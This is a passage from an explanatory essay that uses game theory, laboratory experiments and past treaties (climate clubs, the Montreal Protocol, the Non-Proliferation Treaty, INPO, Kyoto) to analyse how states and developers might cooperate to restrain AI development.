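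He tested the idea in a computer model that divided the world into 15 regions and looked for groups of members that no set of regions would want to change. He ran it for four carbon prices and for tariffs from 0% to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices. The group collapsed in every run, even when it started with the countries that had accepted binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol. Small tariffs greatly increased membership, as long as the carbon price was modest.

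| Minimum carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all regions join | Effect of tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Full participation at 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | Full participation at 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | At least 90% of the possible gain at 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Little gain except at the highest rates, and never full participation |

In the model, if all the other rich countries belonged to a club with a price of $25, joining would cost the United States a net $8.2 billion a year without a tariff. With a 4% tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

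Clubs fail at the highest target carbon price because joining costs more, while the penalty for staying out is the same. A country that suffers a tenth of the world's damage would have to raise its carbon price from $2.50 to $25 when the target is $25, but from $10 to $100 when the target is $100. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply, so most regions prefer to pay the tariff. At medium tariffs, the $100 club produces a lower average carbon price than the $50 club because few regions join.

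A club to limit AI could fail in the same way. A small penalty would be enough to enforce light obligations, such as reporting accidents. But a state that believed it would lose a decisive lead during a long pause would accept a very large penalty rather than pause.

Several of Nordhaus's assumptions help the club. Outsiders do not retaliate, and governments have amended international trade law to allow the tariff. Members also gain from imposing it, so they have no temptation to exempt outsiders. In the model, a 1% American tariff on Chinese goods raises American income by 0.1%. With a ban on selling advanced chips, however, sellers lose revenue, and a member could profit by secretly supplying an outsider. Nordhaus warns that tying a climate treaty to trade could endanger the open trading system, and he presents his results as an extended example. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and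 the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate. He recommends separate but linked agreements on individual greenhouse gases.

Nordhaus also rules out side payments among members, because they can make a coalition unstable. He imagines three regions that can share a gain of 300 if a majority agrees. They might start with 100 each, but two could then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could offer one of those two a better deal, and so on, so no division is stable. This depends on a majority being able to act without the rest. A treaty that needed everyone's consent would avoid this problem, although each state could then hold out for more.

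### Threatening to break up the treaty

The pessimistic result about small treaties depends heavily on what happens after a state leaves. In the ten-state example, the other nine keep cooperating, which is why a state gains by leaving. Chander and Tulkens, in *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities* (1997), assume instead that if some states break away, the remaining ones stop acting as a group and each does only what suits it.

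With this change, a state that leaves the treaty of ten gets 0 instead of 6.5. Seven states that left together would get 3.5 each, which is also less than they would get by staying. Economists say an outcome is in the "core" when, as here, no state or group of states can do better by leaving. Chander and Tulkens call it the "strategically stable" result of negotiations, because it deters free riding by groups as well as by single countries.

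The obvious objection is that the other nine states would hurt themselves by giving up restraint. *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander 2003) defends the prediction that the full treaty is stable by assuming that groups can merge and split freely and care about their final payoffs rather than their immediate ones. In the ten-state example, the nine each get 5.5 a year if they continue to cooperate. If they break up instead, every state gets 0 until the missing state returns, and then 6.5 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, breaking up leaves the nine better off if the missing state returns within a little over three years.

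The nine states therefore need to be patient and to believe that the missing state will return soon. That state has every reason to wait if it expects them to give in first. The threat is also much more dangerous when the treaty covers a catastrophic risk, because carrying it out would mean several years without any restraint. A government might reasonably prefer the safety that nine states can provide to taking that risk.

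### A danger line that everyone can see

In all these examples, each additional state that holds back reduces the danger by the same amount. Other dangers have a threshold, and everyone is safe until it is crossed, when disaster follows. If a treaty only just keeps the danger below the threshold, a single member that cheats will cause the disaster and suffer from it too, so no one has to punish the cheat. "Essentially, nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe," as Barrett put it in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2013).

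Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every member of the group received €0.05 for each chip anyone bought. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players announced a target for the group and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

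When everyone knew that the threshold was 150, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the two that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce success. All ten groups succeeded when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. The six-player climate game described earlier had no pledge stage, and only half the groups avoided a likely loss.

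Uncertainty about the threshold was far more harmful. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the average group bought only 77, and almost every group was certain to suffer the loss. The players had proposed higher targets than before, 166 chips on average, apparently to encourage each other.

The price of the chips explains the collapse. With a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range improves the group's chance by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, so with the €0.05 payment the chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer but costs €1. It is worth €2 to the group, so the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma, where all ten should buy every chip they can but none of them wants to.

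Each chip makes more difference if the threshold is less uncertain. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated that restraint should hold as long as the range of possible thresholds is no wider than *X*/(*c* − *b*), where *X* is each player's loss in a catastrophe, *c* is the cost of an expensive chip and *b* is the payment it brings to each player. In their experiment, this is 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 16 chips. The table shows how much a €1 chip is worth to its buyer when the group is just at the safe total, alongside how the players behaved.

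| Possible threshold | Value of the last €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The remaining six groups in the 145-to-155 version still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range widened to 20 chips, no group was safe. Better information therefore helps cooperation only if it narrows the range enough. Narrowing it from 100 chips to 20 would have achieved almost nothing, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 made a great difference.

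The experiments look discouraging because nobody knows where the dangerous threshold for AI lies, or whether there is one. The players at least knew the range of possible thresholds and could watch a spinning wheel pick a number from it.

The formula gives one reason for hope, because the range of thresholds that an agreement can tolerate grows with the size of the loss. If each player had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the tolerable range would have been about 158 chips wide, and uncertainty over a threshold between 100 and 200 should not have ruined cooperation. Governments that believed an AI catastrophe would be vastly worse than restraint could therefore cooperate despite a good deal of uncertainty. They would still have to trust each other to act, because a player who expects nobody else to buy chips has no reason to buy any, which makes buying none an equilibrium too.

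*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reports that groups facing a very uncertain threshold cooperate less than groups that know where the threshold is, but more than groups that face only gradual harm. A warning that AI may become uncontrollable at some unknown point could therefore lead states to do more than a forecast of steadily growing damage would, though perhaps not enough to keep them safe.

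## What an intermediary can add to a bargain

Parties that cannot turn to a court can still use an intermediary, which may be a single diplomat or an organisation with thousands of staff. The help it can give depends on which of six functions it performs.

| Function | What the intermediary does | Obstacle it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying information | Passes on messages, or tells each party privately what to do | Rivals dare not tell each other the truth |
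| Representing | Negotiates for many people at once | Too many negotiators |
| Proposing terms | Drafts a deal or picks one of several | Each side holds out for its favourite deal |
| Verifying | Inspects and reports | Nobody can see who is cheating |
| Holding funds or penalties | Keeps deposits and pays them out under agreed rules | Cheating pays better than keeping a promise |
| Compelling | Taxes, fines or forbids | Free riders and holdouts |

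A mediator can only carry messages and propose terms. An arbitrator can also compel the parties to accept its decision, if they agreed to arbitration. Someone has to set up and pay for any such body, and the parties may fail to agree on that too.

### Lowering the cost of a deal

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Keohane argued that states will often miss deals that would benefit them all, because they have no firm legal rights against each other, know different things, and find negotiations expensive. He was responding to Coase, whose work some readers took to show that states could settle their externalities without a world government. Keohane argued that states create "regimes" because of these obstacles, meaning shared rules and procedures for a subject such as trade, often with an organisation to run them.

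A regime saves effort because states settle the general rules once and then apply them to each new question. It usually also provides a meeting place and a secretariat, which can mediate and give every member the same information. Two hundred states would need 19,900 channels to keep each other informed directly, but only 200 if they went through a central office.

Regimes also make it easier to trade concessions. Suppose a government could accept inspections of its AI laboratories in return for cheaper imported chips. If one ministry handles laboratories and another handles trade, the first bears the whole burden and will resist. Keohane observed that governments tend to organise their departments around international regimes, so if one regime covers both subjects, a single department is more likely to weigh the gain against the loss.

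The most important service in his account is information. He borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which buyers of used cars cannot tell good ones from bad. If a good car is worth $10,000 and a bad one $4,000, a buyer who thinks both equally likely will pay only $7,000, and owners of good cars may refuse to sell. A dealer with a reputation to protect can vouch for a good car and sell it for close to $10,000. Promises about AI safety pose the same problem, because a sincere promise looks much like an insincere one. Keohane adds that governments that leak have an advantage in making such promises, since outsiders can see whether their officials mean what they say.

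*Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) identifies two properties that make formal organisations useful: centralization and independence. A central body can do a job once for everyone, and an independent one can report something that a powerful member would rather hide. The paper also describes such organisations as representatives of a community of states that can help enforce its commitments. Abbott and other colleagues have since described "orchestration", in which an organisation that cannot command companies or governments can enlist bodies that influence them.

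Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that states use informal bodies rather than strong organisations when they need more speed, flexibility or ambiguity, or weaker enforcement. Such bodies can still propose a "focal point", a solution that each side accepts because it expects the others to accept it too.

A focal point could end the standoff in Fearon's example, where each of two states gets 1 a year under its favourite deal and 0 under the other. In the equilibrium where both hold out, each state expects 0, the same as if it gave in at once. If a mediator tossed a coin to choose the deal, each would expect 0.5 a year. The loser would have no reason to resist as long as it believed the winner would stand firm.

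Easier negotiation is not always better. Keohane notes that with more than two parties there may be no stable division of the gains, as with the three regions sharing 300. If talks take no time or effort, the parties can go on making and breaking coalitions forever. He also warns that a regime can hurt outsiders, as a cartel does. He adds that an institution's usefulness does not prove that states created it for that purpose or that nothing else would have worked.

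### Recommendations that only one side can see

Even a mediator with nothing to offer except messages can change what rivals do. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed this in 1974 with an idea called correlated equilibrium. Suppose two developers have these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Race** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

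Each side would like to be the only one racing, but if both race, the result is a disaster. Without help, they may end up choosing at random. If each holds back with a probability of two-thirds, the other earns 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67 by holding back and 7 × 2/3 = 4.67 by racing. So neither can do better by changing its behaviour, and both race one time in nine.

A mediator could pick one of the three non-disastrous outcomes, each with a probability of one-third, and tell each developer only its own instruction.

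1. A developer told to race knows that its rival was told to hold back. Racing earns 7 and holding back earns 6, so it obeys.
2. A developer told to hold back knows that its rival is equally likely to have heard either instruction. Holding back earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and racing earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so it obeys.

Each developer gets an average of (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, and they never both race. The mediator knows nothing that the developers don't and has no power over them.

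This depends on secrecy. If the mediator announced that both should hold back, each would know it could get 7 by racing. If the mediator publicly tossed a coin to decide who races, both would obey, but each would earn only 4.5 on average.

The mediator's plan could leave the public worse off if even a single racing developer is dangerous. Under the plan, somebody races two times out of three, compared with five times out of nine when the developers choose at random. The mediator can do better by recommending that both hold back half the time and that each race alone a quarter of the time. A developer told to hold back is then only just willing to obey, but the average payoff rises to 5.25 and somebody races only half the time.

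Private recommendations would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer earns more by racing, whatever its rival does, and will ignore advice to hold back. In the earlier two-developer game, such recommendations could help when each decision to rush lowered both developers' payoffs by between 20 and 40. When the loss is below 20, the parties need something stronger than recommendations.

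### Telling a mediator what you would not tell a rival

Aumann's mediator sends messages but does not need to receive any. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator who first listens to both sides. In its model, two states dispute something worth 100, and war would reduce its value. Each state is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and war would destroy a fifth of it, leaving 80. Two equally matched states would each expect 40 from a war, while a strong state facing a weak one would expect 64 and the weak one 16. If each state has an even chance of being strong, a strong one expects (64 + 40)/2 = 52 from fighting, so it rejects an equal split of 50. But if states could get more by claiming to be strong, weak ones would claim it too.

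The best plan for a mediator in this case is to hear each state in private and then act as follows:

- If both say they are weak, it proposes 50 each.
- If only one says it is strong, it proposes 64 for that state and 36 for the other about 69% of the time. Otherwise it proposes 50 each.
- If both say they are strong, it proposes 50 each about 43% of the time. Otherwise it gives up, and they fight.

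A strong state that receives a proposal of 50 cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. It puts the chance that the opponent is weak at 5/12, so the expected value of fighting is 64 × 5/12 + 40 × 7/12 = 50, and it accepts. A weak state that pretends to be strong may get a larger share, but it also risks a war against a strong opponent. These two effects cancel exactly, so the weak state has no reason to lie.

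| Arrangement | Chance of peace |
|---|---|
| No exchange of information | 50% |
| Direct talks in which both sides are honest | 79% |
| Mediator | 86% |
| Arbitrator with power to enforce | 86% |

Direct talks do worse because a weak state has to admit its weakness to its opponent, which then always demands 64. This makes pretending to be strong more attractive, and the only way to discourage it is to let talks break down more often when both states claim to be strong.

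An arbitrator could make a strong state accept about 60 when facing a weak one. A mediator cannot, but it can give the strong state the same amount on average by sometimes proposing 64 and sometimes 50. Hörner and colleagues prove that in their model a mediator always does as well as an arbitrator. This matters for AI agreements because no arbitrator has power over the United States or China.

The result depends on the mediator being willing to quit. When two strong states truthfully report their strength, the mediator knows that both would prefer 50 to a war. Yet more than half the time it has to let them fight, because otherwise every weak state would claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues accept that a mediator that cannot commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks, but they offer evidence that real mediators recognise the value of being able to quit. A mediator in a dispute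 over catastrophic AI risk, however, would be under enormous pressure to keep trying.

Whether a mediator helps also depends on what the parties are hiding. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found no advantage in private mediation when each state's secret was its own cost of fighting. In the model of Hörner and colleagues, the secret is military strength, which affects what both sides would get from a war. By the same reasoning, a mediator might help when developers are hiding how far their research has got, but not when they are hiding only how much they care about safety.

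Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila tested the theory in *Mediating conflict in the lab*, where pairs of players sent messages about their strength either to each other or to a mediator. Players were more honest with the mediator, but peace was no more frequent. The example above suggests one explanation. The plan works in theory partly because it assumes that any state that is indifferent between its options will choose the one the plan requires. But a weak state does equally well by lying, so some may lie, and a strong state that suspects this will expect to do better by fighting than by accepting a share of 50.

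Even so, mediators are often involved in disputes. They took part in 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46% of those from 1990 onwards, according to figures that Hörner and colleagues cite.

### Why a neutral mediator may not be believed

Some mediators have information of their own, perhaps from spies or from years of dealing with one side. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) argues that such a mediator can earn more trust from the parties if it is biased than if it is neutral, contrary to what people often assume.

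Suppose a leading state would lose 20 by giving its rival a concession, such as access to computing power. The rival may be ready to walk out without the concession, or may be bluffing. If the talks collapse, the leading state loses 50. It should therefore concede only if it thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to walk out otherwise.

A mediator investigates how likely a walkout is. One time in four it concludes that the chance is 60%, and otherwise that it is 20%. A neutral mediator who only wants to prevent a collapse will report 60% in either case, because a concession by the leading state always makes a collapse less likely. The leading state knows this and ignores the report. The chance of a walkout is 30% on average, so the state refuses to concede, and the talks collapse 30% of the time.

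A mediator who also dislikes the concession has a reason to be honest. Suppose the mediator also loses 50 from a collapse, and loses 20*b* from the concession, where *b* is its degree of bias towards the leading state.

1. When the true chance is 20%, honesty leads to no concession and an expected loss of 10. Lying leads to a concession, which costs 20*b*. The mediator is honest if *b* is above 0.5.
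2. When the true chance is 60%, honesty leads to a concession, which costs 20*b*. Lying leads to an expected loss of 30. The mediator is honest if *b* is below 1.5.

With a mediator in that range, the leading state concedes when it should, and the talks collapse only 15% of the time. A mediator with a stronger bias would not help either, because it would advise against concessions that the leading state itself should make.

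Kydd illustrates this with two wars. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Russia was friendly to Serbia, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd notes, however, that another scholar doubts that the threat of invasion mattered.

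In a larger study of crises between 1918 and 1988, Christopher Gelpi found that a state challenging another did worse when it was allied with the mediator. This gives some support to the idea that allies can persuade each other to give way. But Kydd admits that many of those mediators were great powers, which may have used threats and rewards as well as advice.

Good mediators of this kind are rare. The best one would be biased towards the state it advises but also know the other side well, and people who know a government well often come to share its views. Washington would be more likely to believe an American ally than a friend of China if told that China was about to abandon an AI agreement, but the ally might know less about Beijing's intentions.

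Kydd disagrees with Hörner and colleagues about whether a mediator would let talks fail after learning enough to save them. Kydd thinks this is not credible if the mediator wants to prevent conflict. Their results are otherwise compatible. A mediator who collects secrets from both sides should be discreet and even-handed, while one who brings their own warnings should be a friend of the side they warn. One person would find it hard to be both, so a negotiation might need two mediators.

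### Inspectors and deposits

When the parties can gain by cheating, talk is not enough, but an intermediary can help by holding deposits. Suppose each developer in the earlier prisoner's dilemma leaves a deposit of 50 with an intermediary and loses it by rushing. If its rival waits, a developer now gets 50 by rushing instead of 100, compared with 60 by waiting. If its rival rushes, it gets −10 by rushing instead of 40, compared with 20 by waiting. Waiting is better in both cases, so neither developer has to trust the other. If both wait, they get their deposits back.

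The deposit has to be larger than the gain from cheating, which is 40 here, and an inspector has to detect the cheating. If the inspector detects cheating only half the time, the deposit has to exceed 80. If rushing alone earned 1,000, as it might for a developer close to winning the race, the deposit would have to exceed 940 even with perfect inspection. A developer might not have that much money, and a state would probably not let anyone else hold its deposit.

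It also matters who receives a forfeited deposit. A rival that receives the money has a reason to make false accusations, and an intermediary that keeps it has a reason to believe them. Destroying the money or giving it to an unconnected charity would avoid both problems.

### The limit on mediation

Most of these results concern two parties. In large groups with private information, the impossibility results hold whatever mediator the parties use. In the earlier example, 100 parties each privately valued a safety measure at 3 or 1, and the measure cost 1.5 per party. Even the best mediator could not raise the chance of carrying out a worthwhile measure above 1.6%.

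An intermediary can do better only by changing the problem, and it seems to have four ways to do that. First, it can compel the parties, for example by charging each of them 1.5. Second, it can bring in outside money. Every party would agree to pay 1, which raises 100 of the 150 needed, so an outsider who contributed the other 50 would secure the measure. But an outsider who also benefits from the measure has the usual reason to let someone else pay.

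An intermediary can bring new information. Suppose an inspector can judge how much a party values the measure and is right 80% of the time. Each party deposits 2.33 in advance, and the inspector returns 1.67 to those it judges to have the lower value. A party that values the measure at 1 then expects to pay 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 2.33 = 1, and one that values it at 3 expects to pay 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 2.33 = 2. Both would accept these terms beforehand, and the payments cover the cost on average, so inspection does not have to be perfect. But someone has to hold the deposits, because a party that the inspector misjudges would want to withdraw. The parties would also try to fool the inspector.

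Finally, an intermediary can reduce the number of negotiators. If two delegates each represented 50 of the parties, their members would almost certainly value the measure at more than 1.5 on average, and the delegates could quickly agree to pay 1.5 a head. But about half of their members would lose 0.5 under that agreement. A delegate who needed every member's consent would face the original problem again, so representation works only if the delegate can bind members who object. Governments can bind their citizens in this way, but campaign groups and industry associations usually cannot bind their members.

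### Paying people when the deal fails

One proposal seems to escape this limit without compulsion. In an ordinary assurance contract, people pledge money towards a public good and pay only if enough others pledge, as on many crowdfunding sites. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a "dominant assurance contract", in which the organiser also promises a bonus to everyone who pledged if too few people do.

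If the four developers each spend their full 100 on shared safety work, each ends up with 160. Suppose the contract needs all four signatures, and the organiser pays each signer 5 if anyone refuses.

| | The other three all sign | At least one of them refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 160 | 105 |
| **Refuse** | 100 | 100 |

Signing is a dominant choice, meaning that it is better for each developer whatever the others do, so all four sign and the organiser never has to pay. It could charge each developer a fee of 10 and make a profit.

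The bonus removes a developer's fear of being the only one to sign. But if one developer refuses, the other three can still collect their bonuses and write a new contract without that developer. A developer that expects this will refuse.

The bonus also does not stop free riding when the contract needs only three signatures. In the earlier example, where the developers chose at random, the safety work did not happen 69% of the time. A bonus of 5 reduces that only to about 60%.

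An agreement is harder to arrange when the organiser doesn't know how much each party values the measure. In the 100-party example, suppose the organiser asks each party for 1.5, needs every signature, and promises each signer a bonus of 0.5 if anyone refuses. A party that values the measure at 3 will always sign. One that values it at 1 loses 0.5 if everyone else signs but gains 0.5 if someone else refuses, so it is willing to sign if it thinks the chance of success is at most one half. In equilibrium, a few such parties refuse, and the measure goes ahead about half the time.

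That is far better than 1.6%, but the organiser loses about 25 per attempt on average, because each failure costs it about 49 in bonuses and a success brings it nothing. Charging more than 1.5 does not help, because parties that value the measure at 1 then need a larger bonus to sign. Whatever price and bonus it chooses, the organiser of such a contract loses roughly 50 for every success, the same sum that an outsider would have had to contribute. No business would offer those terms, though a government or a foundation might, since each success gives the parties a safety measure worth about 200 to them that costs only 150.

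## Intermediaries in earlier agreements on shared hazards

An intermediary costs money and benefits every party to an agreement, including those that don't help fund it. If the parties cannot cooperate to reduce a danger, it is not obvious why they could cooperate to set up an intermediary to help them.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because the body usually costs much less than the restraint it makes possible. In the earlier treaty among ten states, no state would hold back alone, but each would gain 6.5 if all ten did. If an inspectorate costing 6 could get all ten to hold back, one state could pay the full cost and still gain 0.5.

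Each state would much rather another state paid, so all ten may wait for someone else to start. Doubts about whether the inspectorate will work make this worse. If it has only an even chance of success, each state expects to gain 3.25, so at least two have to share the cost.

The state or company with the most at stake may pay to set up an intermediary, or a small group may start one and let others join later. An existing organisation can also take on the task, which avoids much of the setup cost. Laboratory evidence is fairly encouraging. In a four-player experiment, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009, *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*) found that institutions that could punish free riders raised cooperation and earnings, although some attempts to set one up failed.

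The four agreements below all had intermediaries, so they cannot show how often parties fail to establish one. They are better evidence of what intermediaries achieve once established.

| Agreement | Main work of the intermediaries | What an outsider loses |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Assess the science and the substitutes, and pay for cuts in poorer countries | Trade in the restricted chemicals, and the payments |
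| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Inspect nuclear material and share civilian technology | Easy access to that technology |
| US nuclear operators' institute, 1979 | Inspect power plants and share lessons | Affordable insurance |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Review emissions reports and certify credits | Very little |

### The Montreal Protocol

Refrigerators and spray cans once contained chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. The United Nations Environment Programme convened talks on a treaty, and the United States pushed for strict terms. In 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first aimed only to halve the use of CFCs.

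Expert panels advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes. The advice on substitutes helps with a problem of private information, because a company may exaggerate its need for a chemical and diplomats are poorly placed to judge. Many of the experts on substitutes are engineers from industry who can assess such claims. As substitutes improved, the parties went from halving CFCs to eliminating them.

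China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty restricting ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra costs that poorer ones incur by complying. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if other countries joined, mainly with China and India in mind. Members also had to stop trading in the restricted chemicals with countries outside the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

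The parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and the ozone layer is recovering. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties have ratified the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

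Much of this might have happened without intermediaries, because the problem was unusually easy to solve. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and substitutes turned out to be cheap. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the same spending would have brought the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

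Poorer countries had less to gain, and for them the Fund and the trade restrictions probably mattered more. Their effects are hard to separate because both began at about the same time. The Kigali Amendment offers a partial test, since its ban on trading HFCs with countries that haven't joined does not start until 2033. Most countries have joined anyway, which suggests that a trade penalty doesn't have to be in force already for countries to join. But governments know the ban is coming, and the Fund is already paying for cuts.

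Verification has been a weak point, because the parties report their own production. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere announced that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions then fell. The scientists could detect and locate the emissions because the gas mixes into air that anyone can sample.

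### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953, largely to spread civilian nuclear technology, and it opened in 1957. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which wanted more nuclear rivals, together drafted the main parts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the IAEA is now best known for policing. They gave the inspections to the existing agency, so nobody had to found a new one.

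Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. This is a large-scale example of issue linkage, with technology offered instead of money.

The inspectors compare a country's accounts of its uranium and plutonium with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. They try to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, before anyone could turn it into a weapon.

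In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), and three of those, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The treaty was not the only reason so few countries built nuclear weapons. Many countries that could have built a bomb were under American or Soviet protection and had less need of one. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. Other countries may have found the bomb too expensive. Inspections probably helped by reassuring neighbours, but there is no way to test what would have happened without them.

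IAEA inspections have failed badly at least once. Iraq was a member in good standing until the 1991 Gulf War, after which inspectors found a large secret nuclear weapons programme. They had missed it because they were checking only the material that Iraq declared. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives its inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

North Korea was a different kind of failure, because inspectors detected the problem but the agency had no power to correct it. In 1992 they noticed that North Korea's samples did not match its account of how much plutonium it had made. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran is still a member, but by May 2026 it had not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation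 treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

Offering civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint may increase the danger that the agreement is meant to reduce, because the technology can also bring a member closer to a bomb. In 1974 India, which was outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

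### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident at one plant threatened the whole industry. The following month, eight senior utility executives formed a committee to direct the industry's response, according to the National Academies. A panel set up by President Carter also recommended an industry safety body (Claims Journal, 2010). By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

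The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes an unusual arrangement in which nuclear companies oversee the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) but have also given it authority to put pressure on them. INPO evaluates every American plant every two years with help from staff of other companies' plants, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, INPO's reports are confidential, it can take its complaints to a company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown.

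INPO's ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance, so a poor rating acts much like a fine, even though INPO is a voluntary body. The insurer stands to lose money if the inspectors are too lenient. Devanney, a harsh critic of the official regulator, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

Devanney also argues that the industry acted because its members had to share the cost of a meltdown, which supports Friedman's case for shared liability among AI companies. But Congress had introduced the shared payments in 1975, and the companies founded INPO only after the accident in 1979. Liability may have given them a reason to cooperate that they did not take seriously until the accident.

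Every American utility with a nuclear plant is now a member of INPO, and the country has had no nuclear accident since, according to SEJ's *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. There have been close calls, such as in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO had been carrying out inspections for more than two decades by then. It is hard to say how much INPO improved safety, because the government regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Even an industry witness credited both the government and the companies when speaking to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee in 2009.

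Conditions in 1979 were unusually favourable to cooperation. There were few companies, and most sold electricity in their own territory, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. Cooperation survived when they later began to compete. Reliabilityweb describes an Exelon manager who spent a week advising a plant run by a rival, Entergy. New companies may be harder to bring in. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several reactor start-ups are balking at joining INPO.

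### The Kyoto Protocol

Creating intermediaries was not the hard part of the Kyoto Protocol. The secretariat of the 1992 UN climate convention administered it, and two UN bodies had set up a scientific panel on climate change in 1988. Expert teams reviewed countries' emissions reports. Industrial countries were supposed to bring their emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012, and a compliance committee could penalise those that missed their targets.

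Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. But it could avoid this penalty by refusing a new target or leaving the agreement. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw.

The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Months before the final talks, its Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. The protocol set limits for developed countries but none for developing ones, including China and India. Most countries joined, though the majority of them had promised very little.

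The countries with targets generally met them, some by buying credits. Part of the fall in their emissions came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc, not the treaty. Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly half between 1990 and 2012.

Any side payment for stopping a harm can tempt people to cause more of it first. This may have happened with one of Kyoto's intermediaries, a credit scheme that paid factories in developing countries to destroy HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits were worth many times the cost of destroying the gas, and some factories appear to have produced more of it to be paid for destroying it.

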